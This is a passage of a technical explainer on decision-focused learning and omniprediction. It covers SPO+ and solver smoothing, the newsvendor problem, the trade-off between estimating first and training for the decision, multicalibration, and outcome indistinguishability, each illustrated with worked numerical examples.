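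### Smoothing the solver instead

Other methods keep the decision loss and modify the solver so that its output changes gradually. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2024), in a survey also called *Decision-Focused Learning*, distinguish methods that differentiate a solver exactly, methods that first smooth it with a formula, and methods that smooth it with random noise.

Exact differentiation works when the solution already varies smoothly with the costs, as it often does if the objective is quadratic. The solution satisfies a set of optimality equations, and differentiating them gives a linear system. Solving that system shows how the decision responds to a small change in each predicted cost. In *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing*, Cameron, Hartford and colleagues (2021) credit Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter with building the first neural network layer that uses this method, in 2017.

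The solution to a linear problem jumps as the predictions change, so Bryan Wilder and co-authors added a small quadratic term to the objective. In the case of two roads, if w is the share of traffic on the second road, the term added to the predicted cost is (γ/2)(w² + (1 − w)²). The solution is then w = ½ − (ŷ − 1)/(2γ), limited to values between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5 and ŷ = 1.1, 40% of the traffic takes the second road, and that share rises smoothly as ŷ falls.

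Perturbed optimisers add random noise to the predicted costs, solve the problem for each draw and average the decisions. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the solver picks the second road in about 42% of draws at ŷ = 1.1. The method works even if the learner has no access to the solver's internals, but it requires solving the problem many times for each case.

Both kinds of smoothing have less effect farther from the boundary. At x = 1, where the least-squares line predicts 2.9, the quadratic method with γ = 0.5 has a gradient of exactly zero, and the noise changes the decision in fewer than one draw in 10,000. A larger γ or more noise would extend the effect farther from the boundary but would also blur the choice between the roads. SPO+ keeps its slope of 2 however wrong the prediction is.

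### How far the guarantees for SPO+ reach

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ is consistent, meaning that minimising it also minimises the SPO loss when data are unlimited and the model is unrestricted. They assume that, at each x, the costs have a continuous distribution symmetric about its mean, and that only one decision is optimal for that mean. Under these assumptions, the minimiser of the expected SPO+ loss is the conditional mean of the costs.

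The symmetry condition is a real restriction. Suppose the second road costs 0.5 on 60% of days and 3 on the other 40%, and the features give no hint which day is which. Its mean cost is 1.5, so the user should take the first road, which costs 1. The expected SPO+ loss is

0.6·max(0, 2ŷ − 1.5) + 0.4·max(0, 4 − 2ŷ),

which is lowest at ŷ = 0.75. This sends the user down the second road every day, at an average extra cost of 0.5. Least squares predicts 1.5 and gets the decision right. With two options, SPO+ favours the one that is cheaper more often, even if it is dearer on average. A road with occasional long traffic jams has exactly this pattern, so an analyst should check the costs for skew before using SPO+.

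Consistency also doesn't guarantee good decisions from a model that only comes close to the minimum SPO+ risk. Liu and Grigas (2021) show in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* that symmetry alone isn't enough for such a guarantee. In their counterexample, the costs cluster around two points on either side of the mean. As the clusters tighten, the excess SPO+ risk of a certain bad prediction goes to zero, while its excess SPO risk stays the same. They rule this out by assuming that the density of the costs is everywhere at least some fixed fraction of a normal density. For a feasible set with flat sides, an excess SPO+ risk of order ε² then guarantees an excess SPO risk of at most ε, the same square-root relationship that most smooth surrogates have in classification.

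The link is linear when the feasible set has a suitably curved boundary, as in a portfolio problem with a diversification requirement, and the cost distribution meets a stronger symmetry condition. On a curved boundary, the best decision shifts gradually as the costs change instead of jumping between corners. With n training cases, the upper bound on excess SPO risk shrinks like n^(−1/4) when the feasible set has flat sides and like n^(−1/2) when its boundary is curved.

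These sample-size guarantees require the hypothesis class to contain the true conditional mean, and in that case least squares would also reach the best decisions given enough data. The argument for SPO+ rests mainly on misspecified classes, where the theorems don't apply. SPO+ takes account of the decision problem but still has the weaknesses of a convex surrogate, and it can fail badly on these classes. In binary classification it is the hinge loss, up to the scale of the prediction, so on the four-group dataset of Ben-David and colleagues it also picks the linear rule that is wrong 90% of the time.

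### When the mean is the wrong forecast

A perfect forecast of the mean is all a user needs when the cost is linear, but not when it is nonlinear. The standard example is the newsvendor problem, in which a shop must order w units before it knows the demand. Each unsold unit costs the shop o, and each unit it is short costs b. If an item costs $1 to buy and sells for $5, the shop loses $1 on each leftover and $4 on each missed sale, so o = 1 and b = 4.

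Let F(w) be the probability that demand is below w. Ordering one more unit loses o with probability F(w) and saves b otherwise. The shop should keep adding units until the two balance, at o·F(w) = b·(1 − F(w)), or

F(w) = b/(b + o).

If each unsold unit costs a shop $1 and each missed sale costs $4, the shop should order the 80% quantile of demand, the level that demand stays below 80% of the time, because 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If demand is spread evenly between 0 and 100, that quantile is 80 and the mean is 50. Ordering 80 leaves an average of 32 unsold units and 2 missed sales, for an average cost of 32 + 4 × 2 = $40. Ordering 50 leaves an average of 12.5 unsold units and 12.5 missed sales, for an average cost of $62.50. Ordering the mean therefore costs the shop 56% more, even if it forecasts the mean perfectly.

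Training on the decision loss is easy in this case because the model can output the order itself and the cost is convex in the order, with a slope of o when the shop has too much and −b when it has too little. Statisticians call this method quantile regression. However, Liu cites newsvendor problems with several products in which no point forecast of demand leads to the best order.

Cameron and colleagues study costs that multiply two predicted quantities. Suppose dry and wet days are equally common, and a depot has 10 orders with a 10-minute drive on dry days and 30 orders with a 30-minute drive on wet days. It averages (100 + 900)/2 = 500 order-minutes a day. An analyst who forecasts the average number of orders and the average drive time separately and multiplies them gets 20 × 20 = 400, and so wrongly prefers this depot to one with a steady 450. Cameron and colleagues prove that the loss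 from such mistakes can be unboundedly larger than the loss from training on the decision, even if every mean is forecast perfectly. They also prove that forecasting the means is optimal when the costs are linear in the predicted quantities.

Ordinary forecasting could handle the depot example if the analyst forecast the product directly, but someone would first have to notice that the two quantities move together. Cameron and colleagues list published applications, including vehicle routing, that multiply separate forecasts instead. Training on the decision loss would account for the correlation even if nobody noticed it, although Cameron and colleagues show that this approach can also fall short of the best decision in some problems.

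### Estimating first or training for the decision

A demand forecaster could avoid the problem with the mean by estimating the whole distribution of demand. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of fitting the same probability model. Estimate-then-optimise fits the parameters by maximum likelihood, then chooses the best decision under the fitted model. Integrated training chooses the parameters whose decisions would have produced the lowest loss on the data.

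Suppose the shop in the newsvendor problem correctly models demand as normal. Estimate-then-optimise computes the 80% quantile from the sample mean and standard deviation, which draw on every observation. Integrated training sets the order to the 80% quantile of the past demands, which makes less use of the data. In large samples, its average excess cost is about 1.5 times as high, so it needs about 50% more data to do equally well.

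Suppose instead that demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, while the shop still assumes a normal one. Even with unlimited data, maximum likelihood finds a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100, so the shop orders 184 units instead of the correct 161, at an average excess cost of about $2.50 per order. Integrated training converges to a normal distribution whose 80% quantile is 161, even if it fits the rest of the demand distribution badly. Its average excess cost after n observations is roughly 200/n dollars, which drops below $2.50 after about 80 observations and keeps falling.

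Elmachtoub and colleagues prove a general version for smooth cost functions. With n observations, the excess cost of each method is approximately

- estimate-then-optimise: K₁ + (random error)/√n + G₁/n
- integrated training: K₂ + G₂/n

K₁ and K₂ are the excess losses that remain with unlimited data, and K₂ is never larger than K₁. G₁ and G₂ are random quantities that depend on how precisely each method estimates the parameters. The random error averages zero but makes the result less predictable. Integrated training is therefore at least as good on both leading terms.

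If the model is well specified, K₁, K₂ and the random error are zero, so only the last terms remain. Estimate-then-optimise then has the advantage, because G₁ is less likely than G₂ to exceed any given level. Elmachtoub and other co-authors had shown in 2023 that, with unlimited data, estimate-then-optimise performs better than integrated training if the model is well specified and worse if it is misspecified. But the slightest misspecification reversed that ranking, so it was a poor guide for practitioners, whose models are always at least slightly wrong.

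The 2025 paper also covers the intermediate case, where the model is nearly right and G₁ can still be the smaller term. When it is, estimate-then-optimise makes very large losses less likely, up to an error that vanishes as n grows, even though integrated training has the lower long-run loss. With a nearly right model, estimating first also tends to do better on average when the dataset is small. For example, if K₁ exceeds K₂ by 0.001 and the average of G₂ exceeds that of G₁ by 2, integrated training becomes better on average at about n = 2/0.001 = 2,000.

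For linear problems the contrast can be sharper. Liu and Grigas credit *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (2022), by Yichun Hu, Nathan Kallus and Xiaojie Mao, with a guarantee for least squares that shrinks like n^(−1/2) when the feasible set has flat sides, against n^(−1/4) for SPO+. Ignoring constants, the upper bound on excess cost with 10,000 cases would be 0.01 for least squares and 0.1 for SPO+. Liu and Grigas leave open whether a better proof would improve the SPO+ bound.

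Liu's explanation is that the decision loss filters out information. If the second road costs 6.5 and the model predicts 2, the user still makes the right choice, so the SPO loss is zero and the learner gets no correction. Least squares still corrects for the error of 4.5. That correction helps place the whole line, including the point where it crosses 1, when the costs do follow a straight line, but it pulls the crossing point away from where it should be when they don't.

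### What experiments have found

In simulated shortest-path problems, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that the benefit of SPO+ generally grew as the model became more misspecified. When the true relation was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained with SPO+ even beat a random forest, a much more flexible method that averages many decision trees.

Liu and Grigas simulated a portfolio choice among 50 assets with a diversification requirement. The returns depended on the features through a polynomial, and raising its degree made a linear model more misspecified. They trained linear models and small neural networks (one hidden layer of 256 units) with four losses: SPO, SPO+, squared error and absolute error. They could train on the SPO loss directly because the curved feasible set makes the decision vary smoothly with the prediction. They ran 50 trials per setting, each with 10,000 test cases.

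With linear models, all four losses did about equally well at degrees 1 and 2, and SPO and SPO+ did better than the others at higher degrees. The results were similar with neural networks, where SPO did best at high degrees and SPO+ did best of the three surrogates. Using a moderately flexible model therefore didn't remove the benefit, although these networks are tiny by current standards.

Cameron and colleagues simulated a facility placement problem in which cost is demand multiplied by travel time. Even with perfect forecasts of average demand and average travel time, the two-stage method fell further behind as they raised the correlation between the two.

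In these experiments the researchers chose how wrong the model would be, or how strong the correlation would be. The experiments therefore show that the mechanism works, but not how often models of real problems are misspecified enough for it to matter. Cameron and colleagues wanted to test the published applications they had listed, but could not get the raw data for any of them.

### Objections and replies

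A model trained for one decision can do poorly on another. In the road example, suppose the first road's cost rises from 1 to 4 and the second road's costs stay the same. The user should still take the first road only at x = 0. The least-squares line predicts that the second road will cost 4.7 there, so it now gives the right choice at every x. The line 3.75 − 3x, which did better when the first road cost 1, predicts 3.75 at x = 0. The user therefore takes the second road, which actually costs 6.5, and the average SPO loss is 0.625.

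The model can be retrained when the price changes. The past costs of the second road are still on file, and training on them with the new price would move the line. A delivery company that plans routes every morning for the same fleet might retrain a few times a year, which seems worthwhile for better routes. Retraining is more of a burden when costs change daily or when each training run involves thousands of hard optimisation problems. Liu describes several ways to reduce the computation, such as training a fast approximate solver or learning a substitute for the decision loss that is faster to compute.

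The strange predictions are also a worry. The line 3.75 − 3x predicts a cost of −5.25 at x = 3, and a planner who saw that would reasonably stop trusting the system. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest minimising a weighted average of the SPO loss and squared error, which keeps the predictions closer to the data. The mixture should also recover some of the information that the decision loss discards, but the learner has to choose the weight.

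Supporters can also argue that the loss of information is useful, because it shows where new data would be worth collecting. If the model predicts that the second road will cost 2.9, give or take 1, more observations at that x cannot change the choice. If the prediction is 1.1, give or take 0.3, they could. Liu describes methods that collect data only in the second situation. These methods can need much less data than random sampling when few cases lie close to the boundary.

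Training on the decision loss has other limits that cannot be answered this way. The standard methods need the full cost vector for past cases, including the costs of roads that nobody took. They also assume known constraints, because a decision based on mispredicted constraints may be impossible to carry out. And whoever trains the model must know the decision in advance. A delivery company does, but a weather service issues the same forecast to farmers, airlines and umbrella owners, whose costs it doesn't know.

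## The case for one predictor that serves every loss

Gopalan and colleagues proposed omniprediction in 2021 for forecasters who, like the weather service, don't know their users' loss functions. A doctor might use the same estimate of heart disease risk to decide whether to suggest a daily aspirin and whether to recommend cardiac catheterisation (threading a tube into the heart through a blood vessel), but a needless catheterisation does far more harm than a needless aspirin. A hospital that buys a risk model may also lack the patient records used to train it, so it could not retrain the model even if it knew its own loss function exactly.

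With an omnipredictor, the learner trains once, without choosing a loss, and each user then post-processes the forecasts.

### The definition

A predictor p is an omnipredictor for a family of losses L and a hypothesis class C, with error ε, if every loss ℓ in L satisfies

E[ℓ(k(p(x)), y)] ≤ (lowest E[ℓ(c(x), y)] for any c in C) + ε.

- **The loss family L** contains every loss that a user might turn out to have. The learner has to know the family, but not which of its members will matter.
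- **The comparison class C** contains rules that go straight from features to an action, such as linear functions or small decision trees. The best rule can be different for each loss, so the same p has to match one linear rule for the umbrella owner and perhaps another for an airline.
- **The error ε** is the largest shortfall allowed, on average per case, in the units of the loss.
- **The post-processing function k** gives the best action for loss ℓ if the forecast were the true probability. For squared loss k(v) is v itself, and for absolute loss it is 1 when v is at least one half and 0 otherwise.

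The 2021 definition allows any function of the forecast as k, but the paper's guarantees use this one with small adjustments.

By this definition, p* is an omnipredictor for every family and every class, with zero error. It is more useful to ask whether a learner can find another omnipredictor with a reasonable amount of data and computation. That predictor doesn't have to belong to C, and often it can't.

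### Two users and one linear score

The earlier example p*(x) = x₁/(x₁ + x₂) shows why. The best rule is x₁ > x₂ for a user with a threshold of 0.5 and x₁ > 4x₂ for one with a threshold of 0.8. Both rules are linear, but no single linear score works for both users.

Suppose the learner trains for the first user and gets the score x₁ − x₂. The cases (0.5, 0.1) and (1, 0.6) both score 0.4, but their true probabilities are 0.83 and 0.625, and the second user should act only on the first case. Recalibration, the usual remedy for bad probabilities, fits a curve that converts each score into an outcome frequency. Any such curve gives both cases the same forecast, so the second user still cannot tell them apart.

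Training for the second user instead creates the same problem for the first. The points (0.2, 0.3) and (1, 0.5) have true probabilities of 0.4 and 0.67, but the score x₁ − 4x₂ is −1 for both, so the first user cannot tell which one to act on. A predictor that serves both users cannot be a recalibrated linear score.

### Multicalibration

Gopalan and colleagues took their method from research on fairness. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) were concerned with lenders that treat a whole community as a single risk. Suppose half of a community's mortgage applicants are certain to repay and the other half are certain to default. A predictor that gives every applicant a 0.5 chance of repaying is calibrated on that community, but the lender may then reject the applicants who would repay. This can happen without anyone intending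 it, because a learner gains little by studying a community closely if it is small or offers little profit.

Their remedy, multicalibration, requires a predictor to be calibrated on every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap and need not correspond to race or sex. For example, the collection might contain every group defined by a combination of four attributes. If one of those combinations identifies the reliable applicants, the forecasts for them must match their repayment rate. Requiring calibration on every conceivable group would amount to requiring p*. Multicalibration also does little for a community with too few past loans in the data, or one whose reliable members have the same recorded attributes as the others.

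Multicalibration reduces accuracy very little, unlike many fairness requirements. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a learner can make any predictor multicalibrated with almost no increase in squared error, and that if the correction changes the forecasts a lot, it moves them closer to p*.

Gopalan and colleagues restated the condition so that it covers any numerical function of the features as well as membership of a group. Collect all the cases that receive the same forecast, and let the forecast equal the outcome frequency among them. The predictor is α-multicalibrated for C if, within each such set of cases, every c in C satisfies

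|Cov(c(x), y)| ≤ α.

The covariance Cov(c(x), y) is E[c(x)·y] − E[c(x)]·E[y], which is zero when the two are uncorrelated. If c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and a share q of the cases are members, the covariance is q(1 − q) times the difference in outcome frequency between members and non-members. For the mortgage applicants with a forecast of 0.5, the reliable half has a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 with repayment. (The paper's main theorem needs the bound only on average over the sets, which spares the learner from checking very small ones.)

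In the example with p*(x) = x₁/(x₁ + x₂), Gopalan and colleagues note that an omnipredictor for the two functions x₁ and x₂ is close to optimal at every ratio of costs. A short calculation shows why. Take the cases with forecast v, and suppose x₁ and x₂ are both uncorrelated with the outcome among them. Then so is the combination (1 − v)x₁ − v·x₂, which equals (x₁ + x₂)(p*(x) − v). For a given x, the average of y − v is p*(x) − v, so the covariance is

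E[(x₁ + x₂)(p*(x) − v)²] = 0.

Since x₁ + x₂ is always positive, p*(x) must equal v for all of these cases. So multicalibration for just two functions recovers the true probability exactly, and both users can apply their own thresholds to it. Few real outcomes follow such a convenient formula, and when they don't, a multicalibrated predictor can be far from p*.

### Why multicalibration is enough

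The main theorem covers every loss that is convex in the action and has slope at most B, meaning that changing the action by some amount changes the loss by at most B times that amount. If p is α-multicalibrated for C, then p is an omnipredictor for C and these losses, with an error of at most 2αB. The family includes logistic loss, hinge loss, squared loss, and absolute loss that weights the two kinds of mistake unequally. For squared loss, the slope only has to be bounded for actions between 0 and 1. The slope of exponential loss is unbounded, so Gopalan and colleagues restrict it to a range of actions and accept a small extra error.

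To see why the theorem holds, take the days with a rain forecast of 0.3 and any rule c from the class. Suppose, for example, that the loss is squared loss and that c chooses the action 0.2 on half of these days and 0.6 on the other half, with no relation to whether it rains. The average loss of c on these days is then 0.26.

1. Multicalibration limits the covariance between c(x) and rain, so the average action is nearly the same on rainy days as on dry ones. In the illustration both averages are 0.4.
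2. The loss is convex, so by Jensen's inequality c would do at least as well on the rainy days if it took its average rainy-day action on all of them. The same is true of the dry days.
3. Nobody can follow that plan exactly, because it requires knowing whether it will rain. But the two averages are so close that taking the overall average action every day instead adds at most 2αB to the loss. In the illustration it adds nothing, and a constant action of 0.4 has a loss of 0.22.
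4. Post-processing picks the constant action that is best when it rains on 30% of days. For squared loss that is 0.3, with a loss of 0.21, and it can never be worse than the constant action from the previous step.

The same argument works for every forecast, and averaging over forecasts gives the theorem. The argument uses only the convexity and slope of the loss, so one predictor serves the whole family. It also requires no assumption about p*, so the guarantee holds however badly the class is misspecified, whereas the guarantees for SPO+ required a class that contains the true conditional mean. This is a strong case for omniprediction when the learner doesn't know the costs and doesn't trust the model.

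Because covariance is linear, the theorem extends from C to weighted sums of its members. If the absolute values of the weights total at most W, the error is at most 2αBW. A single predictor that is multicalibrated for the individual features therefore does at least about as well as linear regression on squared loss, logistic regression on logistic loss and a linear support vector machine on hinge loss. It can also do much better. In one of the paper's examples, the best linear function of two yes-or-no features has an average absolute loss of 0.25, while every sufficiently multicalibrated predictor gets close to zero.

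The possible extra loss depends on the stakes. For the umbrella owner, B is 0.9, so with α = 0.01 the extra loss is at most 0.018 a day. In Elkan's illustration, approving a fraudulent $1,000 payment costs the bank $1,020 more than refusing it. The same predictor could cost the bank up to about $20 more per payment than the best rule in the class, which is as much as the bank earns on a legitimate payment. A predictor meant for users like the bank needs a much smaller α.

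### Learning a multicalibrated predictor

The learner begins with a single group that contains every case, and forecasts the overall outcome frequency for all of them. It then proceeds as follows:

1. In each group that is not too small, search for a yes-or-no function of the features that is correlated with the outcome.
2. Split the group into the cases where the function is 1 and those where it is 0.
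3. Re-estimate the outcome frequency in each part, and use it as the new forecast.
4. If there are now too many groups, merge those with nearly equal forecasts.
5. Repeat until the search finds nothing in any group.

In the earlier example, the chance of rain is 0.05 on half of all days and 0.55 on the other half, and the forecaster announces 0.30 every day. If a low barometer reading marks the wetter days, its covariance with rain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Splitting the days by this reading gives forecasts of 0.05 and 0.55, the true probabilities.

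The procedure has to stop because every split reduces the squared error. Within the group, the reduction is at least four times the square of the covariance, or 0.0625 in the rain example. A merge can raise the error, but only slightly, since the merged forecasts were almost equal. The error starts at no more than 0.25 and cannot go below zero, so only a limited number of splits can occur. Squared error measures the progress of training, even though training doesn't use any user's loss.

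This procedure is one of the boosting algorithms that build a branching program, which can tolerate the random label noise in Long and Servedio's result. Yishay Mansour and David McAllester developed an early version in 2002. Researchers already knew that such algorithms could achieve a low error rate, and Gopalan and colleagues showed that the algorithms' output, with simple post-processing, is also competitive on a broad family of convex losses.

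The search in the first step is the hard part, and it requires a weak agnostic learner. Whenever some function in C has a covariance of at least α with the outcome, this learner must return a function whose covariance with the outcome is at least some smaller positive amount. Roughly speaking, if some rule in the class is right 70% of the time, the learner has to find a rule that is right 51% of the time. "Agnostic" means that the learner cannot assume any rule in the class is perfect.

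For a short list of functions, a learner seeking multicalibration can try each one, but for rich classes the task can be very hard. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration for a class is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning for that class. A learner who wants to compete with the best yes-or-no linear rule therefore faces a version of the problem that originally led learners to use convex surrogates, which was finding the linear rule with the fewest errors.

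The original procedure can also produce a very large predictor. For yes-or-no outcomes with α = 0.1, the paper's worst-case upper bound on the number of groups is 192,000, even if the search always returns a function with the full covariance it seeks. Later algorithms need far less data than the early ones (Noarov and Roth, 2026, *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*). In 2024, Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, was still sceptical of theorists who recommended multicalibrated models as an easy solution. She questioned how the approach would work with very many features or possible diagnoses, and noted that there were few empirical results.

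### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee is only relative to the comparison class. Suppose x consists of three random bits, and y is 1 when the number of ones among them is even. The bits determine y, but no linear function of them is correlated with it. The constant forecast of 0.5 is therefore perfectly multicalibrated for linear functions and is an omnipredictor for them with zero error, even though relying on it is no better than tossing a coin.

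Gopalan and colleagues use this example to show that the theorem cannot extend to thresholded rules. The rule "predict 1 if at least two bits are ones" is right whenever one or two of the bits are ones, which is six of the eight combinations, so its error rate is 25%. No post-processing of the constant forecast can bring the error rate below 50%. Thresholding the sum of the bits gives a rule that is correlated with the outcome, even though the sum itself is not.

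The same example shows that the guarantee can fail for non-convex losses. Suppose the action is a real number, and the loss is 1 when its sign gives the wrong answer and 0 when it gives the right one. The linear function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5 then has an average loss of 0.25, while the constant forecast again has 0.5. The second step of the proof fails because this loss is a step function, so Jensen's inequality doesn't apply.

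This limit matters when comparing omnipredictors with surrogate losses. In the four-group dataset of Ben-David and colleagues, where every standard convex surrogate picks the linear rule that is wrong 90% of the time, the feature x has a covariance of only −0.005 with the outcome (coded as 0 or 1). A constant forecast of 0.5 is therefore 0.005-multicalibrated for x, and by the theorem its hinge loss can exceed that of the best linear score by at most 0.01. The gap is exactly that large, since the forecast has a hinge loss of 1 and the best linear score has 0.99. But someone who uses this omnipredictor is wrong half the time, while the rule "yes if x is above zero" is wrong only 10% of the time.

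Adding the thresholded rules themselves to C solves the problem. The rule "x is above zero" has a covariance of 0.2 with the outcome, so the procedure would split the cases at zero and forecast 0.9 on one side and 0.1 on the other. These forecasts already match the best linear rule. Two more splits, at 0.5 and −0.5, would separate the distant cases from the central ones and remove the remaining errors.

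The learner can find these splits by sorting the cases when there is only one feature, but with many features, finding a good threshold rule is the hard problem described above. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Okoroafor and co-authors showing that multicalibration for thresholds of the functions in C gives omniprediction for a far wider family of losses, including every proper loss and many non-convex ones.

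Multicalibration implies omniprediction, but an omnipredictor need not be multicalibrated. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that it need not even be right on average. In their example, which is similar to the one with three bits, the forecast stays at 0.5 whenever the outcome will be 0 and rises to 1 whenever the outcome will be 1. The average forecast is then 0.75, although the outcome is 1 only half the time.

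This predictor is still an omnipredictor, because moving a forecast towards p* never makes anyone's decision worse. If the move crosses a user's decision threshold, the user's action changes to the right one; otherwise, the action stays the same. Users therefore cannot read the forecasts of an arbitrary omnipredictor as frequencies, but they can if the learner built it through multicalibration.

A learner who only wants good decisions may therefore need less than multicalibration. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* that overall calibration and multiaccuracy together are enough for many common losses. Multiaccuracy requires forecast errors to be uncorrelated with each function in C over all cases together.

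## Why indistinguishable outcomes imply good decisions

The 2022 result of Gopalan and colleagues relies on a second proof of omniprediction, which doesn't need convex losses. Nobody can learn the true probability p* exactly, but a learner can find a predictor that a chosen set of tests cannot distinguish from p*. With the right tests, that predictor leads to good decisions.

### A world built from the forecasts

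Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) proposed testing a predictor this way in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. They wanted to give meaning to probabilities for events that happen only once, such as one patient's survival.

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that receives patients' files, each with the patient's features x and a five-year outcome. In one set of files, the outcome y is real. In the other, a computer has replaced it with a simulated outcome ỹ, which is 1 with probability p(x), where p is the predictor. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI) if every test the board can run gives nearly the same average result on both sets.

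How demanding this is depends on what the board can see. If it sees only the files, OI is essentially multiaccuracy. If each file also shows the forecast p(x), OI is essentially multicalibration. At both levels a suitable predictor always exists, and its size need only be proportional to the size of the largest test divided by ε², where ε is the allowed difference. This holds however complicated p* is. (Dwork and colleagues also define two stricter levels, at which the board can query the program about patients of its choice or read its code. Predictors that pass those may have to be far larger.)

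A predictor can pass without being close to p*. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half certain to die, but no practical test can distinguish the two groups. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone then passes, because the board cannot distinguish the real outcomes from coin tosses.

### Moving to the simulated world and back

In the simulated world, p is the true probability by construction. Post-processing p is therefore the best possible policy there, for any loss. Gopalan and colleagues use two conditions to bring this advantage back to the real world. Both must hold for every loss ℓ in the family, and the second must also hold for every rule c in the comparison class:

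- **Decision OI:** the post-processed forecast k(p(x)) has the same expected loss in both worlds, to within ε.
- **Hypothesis OI:** the rule c(x) has the same expected loss in both worlds, to within ε.

The proof that p is an omnipredictor then takes three steps:

1. By decision OI, E[ℓ(k(p(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(k(p(x)), ỹ)] + ε.
2. Post-processing is optimal in the simulated world, so E[ℓ(k(p(x)), ỹ)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), ỹ)].
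3. By hypothesis OI, E[ℓ(c(x), ỹ)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + ε.

Together these steps give E[ℓ(k(p(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + 2ε. Switching from real to simulated outcomes adds one ε to the bound, and switching back adds the other. The second step holds at each x separately, whatever the shape of the loss.

The forecaster who announces a 0.30 chance of rain every day shows what happens when one condition fails. The true chance is 0.55 on days with a low barometer reading and 0.05 on the other half of days. The umbrella owner's average losses are:

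| | Real world | Simulated world |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast (carry the umbrella every day) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Carry it only when the barometer is low | 0.045 | 0.17 |

Decision OI holds exactly, but hypothesis OI fails by 0.125. In the simulated world, it rains on 30% of days whatever the barometer reads, so leaving the umbrella at home on half the days looks like a bad policy, even though it is the better one in the real world.

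Gopalan and colleagues combine the two conditions into one, called loss OI, which requires the difference between the loss of c and the loss of the post-processed forecast to be nearly the same in both worlds. Loss OI is stricter than omniprediction, which only requires the forecast to do about as well as c. Gopalan and colleagues construct a multicalibrated predictor, and hence an omnipredictor for convex losses, that fails loss OI when the loss is the fourth power of the error. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, loss OI implies both decision OI and hypothesis OI.

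### From losses to correlations

A learner cannot check these conditions one loss at a time if the family is infinite. Fortunately, both reduce to statements about the forecast error y − p(x). Define

Δℓ(a) = ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0),

which is how much more action a costs when the outcome is 1 than when it is 0. Since y is either 0 or 1, ℓ(a, y) = ℓ(a, 0) + y·Δℓ(a), and the same holds for ỹ. Subtracting one from the other cancels ℓ(a, 0) and leaves (y − ỹ)·Δℓ(a). At each x the average of ỹ is p(x), so for any rule a(x),

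E[ℓ(a(x), y)] − E[ℓ(a(x), ỹ)] = E[Δℓ(a(x))·(y − p(x))].

For the umbrella owner, Δℓ is −0.1 for carrying the umbrella and 0.9 for leaving it. With the constant forecast, the average error is 0.25 on low-barometer days and −0.25 on the others. The right-hand side for the barometer rule is therefore 0.5 × (−0.1) × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (−0.25) = −0.125, which matches the table.

For decision OI, the action k(p(x)) depends only on the forecast. If p is calibrated, its errors average to zero among cases with the same forecast, so the right-hand side is zero for every loss. If p is roughly calibrated, the right-hand side is at most the ECE times the largest absolute value of Δℓ.

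For hypothesis OI, the right-hand side is the correlation between the forecast errors and the function Δℓ(c(x)). The condition is therefore multiaccuracy, but for the functions Δℓ(c(x)) instead of the rules c(x) themselves. Gopalan and colleagues call the combination of overall calibration and multiaccuracy *calibrated multiaccuracy*. The functions that multiaccuracy has to cover depend on the losses and the rules:

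- For squared loss, Δℓ(a) = (1 − a)² − a² = 1 − 2a. For logistic loss, written as ln(1 + e^a) − y·a, it is −a. Both are linear in a, so multiaccuracy for C is enough if C includes the constant functions. (The best action under logistic loss, ln(p/(1 − p)), is unbounded, so the proof cuts it off at a large value and accepts a small extra error.)
- For the fourth power of the error, Δℓ(a) = 1 − 4a + 6a² − 4a³. Multiaccuracy then has to cover c, c² and c³.
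- If every rule in C gives only a yes or a no, any function of c(x) is a constant plus a multiple of c(x). Multiaccuracy for C then covers every bounded loss, convex or not. If |Δℓ| never exceeds 1, and the calibration and multiaccuracy errors are each at most α, the omniprediction error is at most 4α.
- If the rules give numbers and the loss is not convex, the errors must also be uncorrelated with whether c(x) falls in each of many narrow intervals. When c is linear, finding such correlations can be as hard as finding the best linear threshold rule.

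In the earlier example with three random bits, where y is 1 when the number of ones is even, the rule "predict 1 if at least two bits are ones" has an error rate of 25% in the real world. In the simulated world of the constant forecast of 0.5, the rule's error rate is 50%, so the constant forecast fails hypothesis OI if C includes this rule. A forecast of 0.75 when at least two bits are ones and 0.25 otherwise is calibrated, and its errors are uncorrelated with the rule. Post-processing this forecast for the 0-1 loss, which isn't convex, gives an error rate of 25%.

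### Alternating the two corrections

Multiaccuracy alone can be useless for decisions. In *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) give an example that also works with three random bits. The outcome is now the third bit, and the comparison class contains every function of the number of ones. The predictor uses the first bit as its forecast. Swapping the first and third bits doesn't change the number of ones, so both bits have the same correlation with every function in the class, which makes the predictor perfectly multiaccurate.

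However, the first bit carries no information about the third. The outcome is 1 half the time whatever the forecast is, so no post-processing of the forecast can do better than a coin toss. The class contains a rule that is right 75% of the time, which is to guess the majority value of the bits.

Recalibration replaces both forecasts with 0.5. The new predictor is calibrated, but it is no longer multiaccurate, because its errors are correlated with the number of ones. The algorithm of Gopalan and colleagues therefore alternates between the two corrections:

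1. Search the class for a function c that is correlated with the error y − p(x). If there is one, add a small multiple of c to the forecast and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. Repeat until the search finds nothing.
2. Estimate the ECE. If it is too high, group the cases with similar forecasts, replace each group's forecast with its outcome frequency, and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

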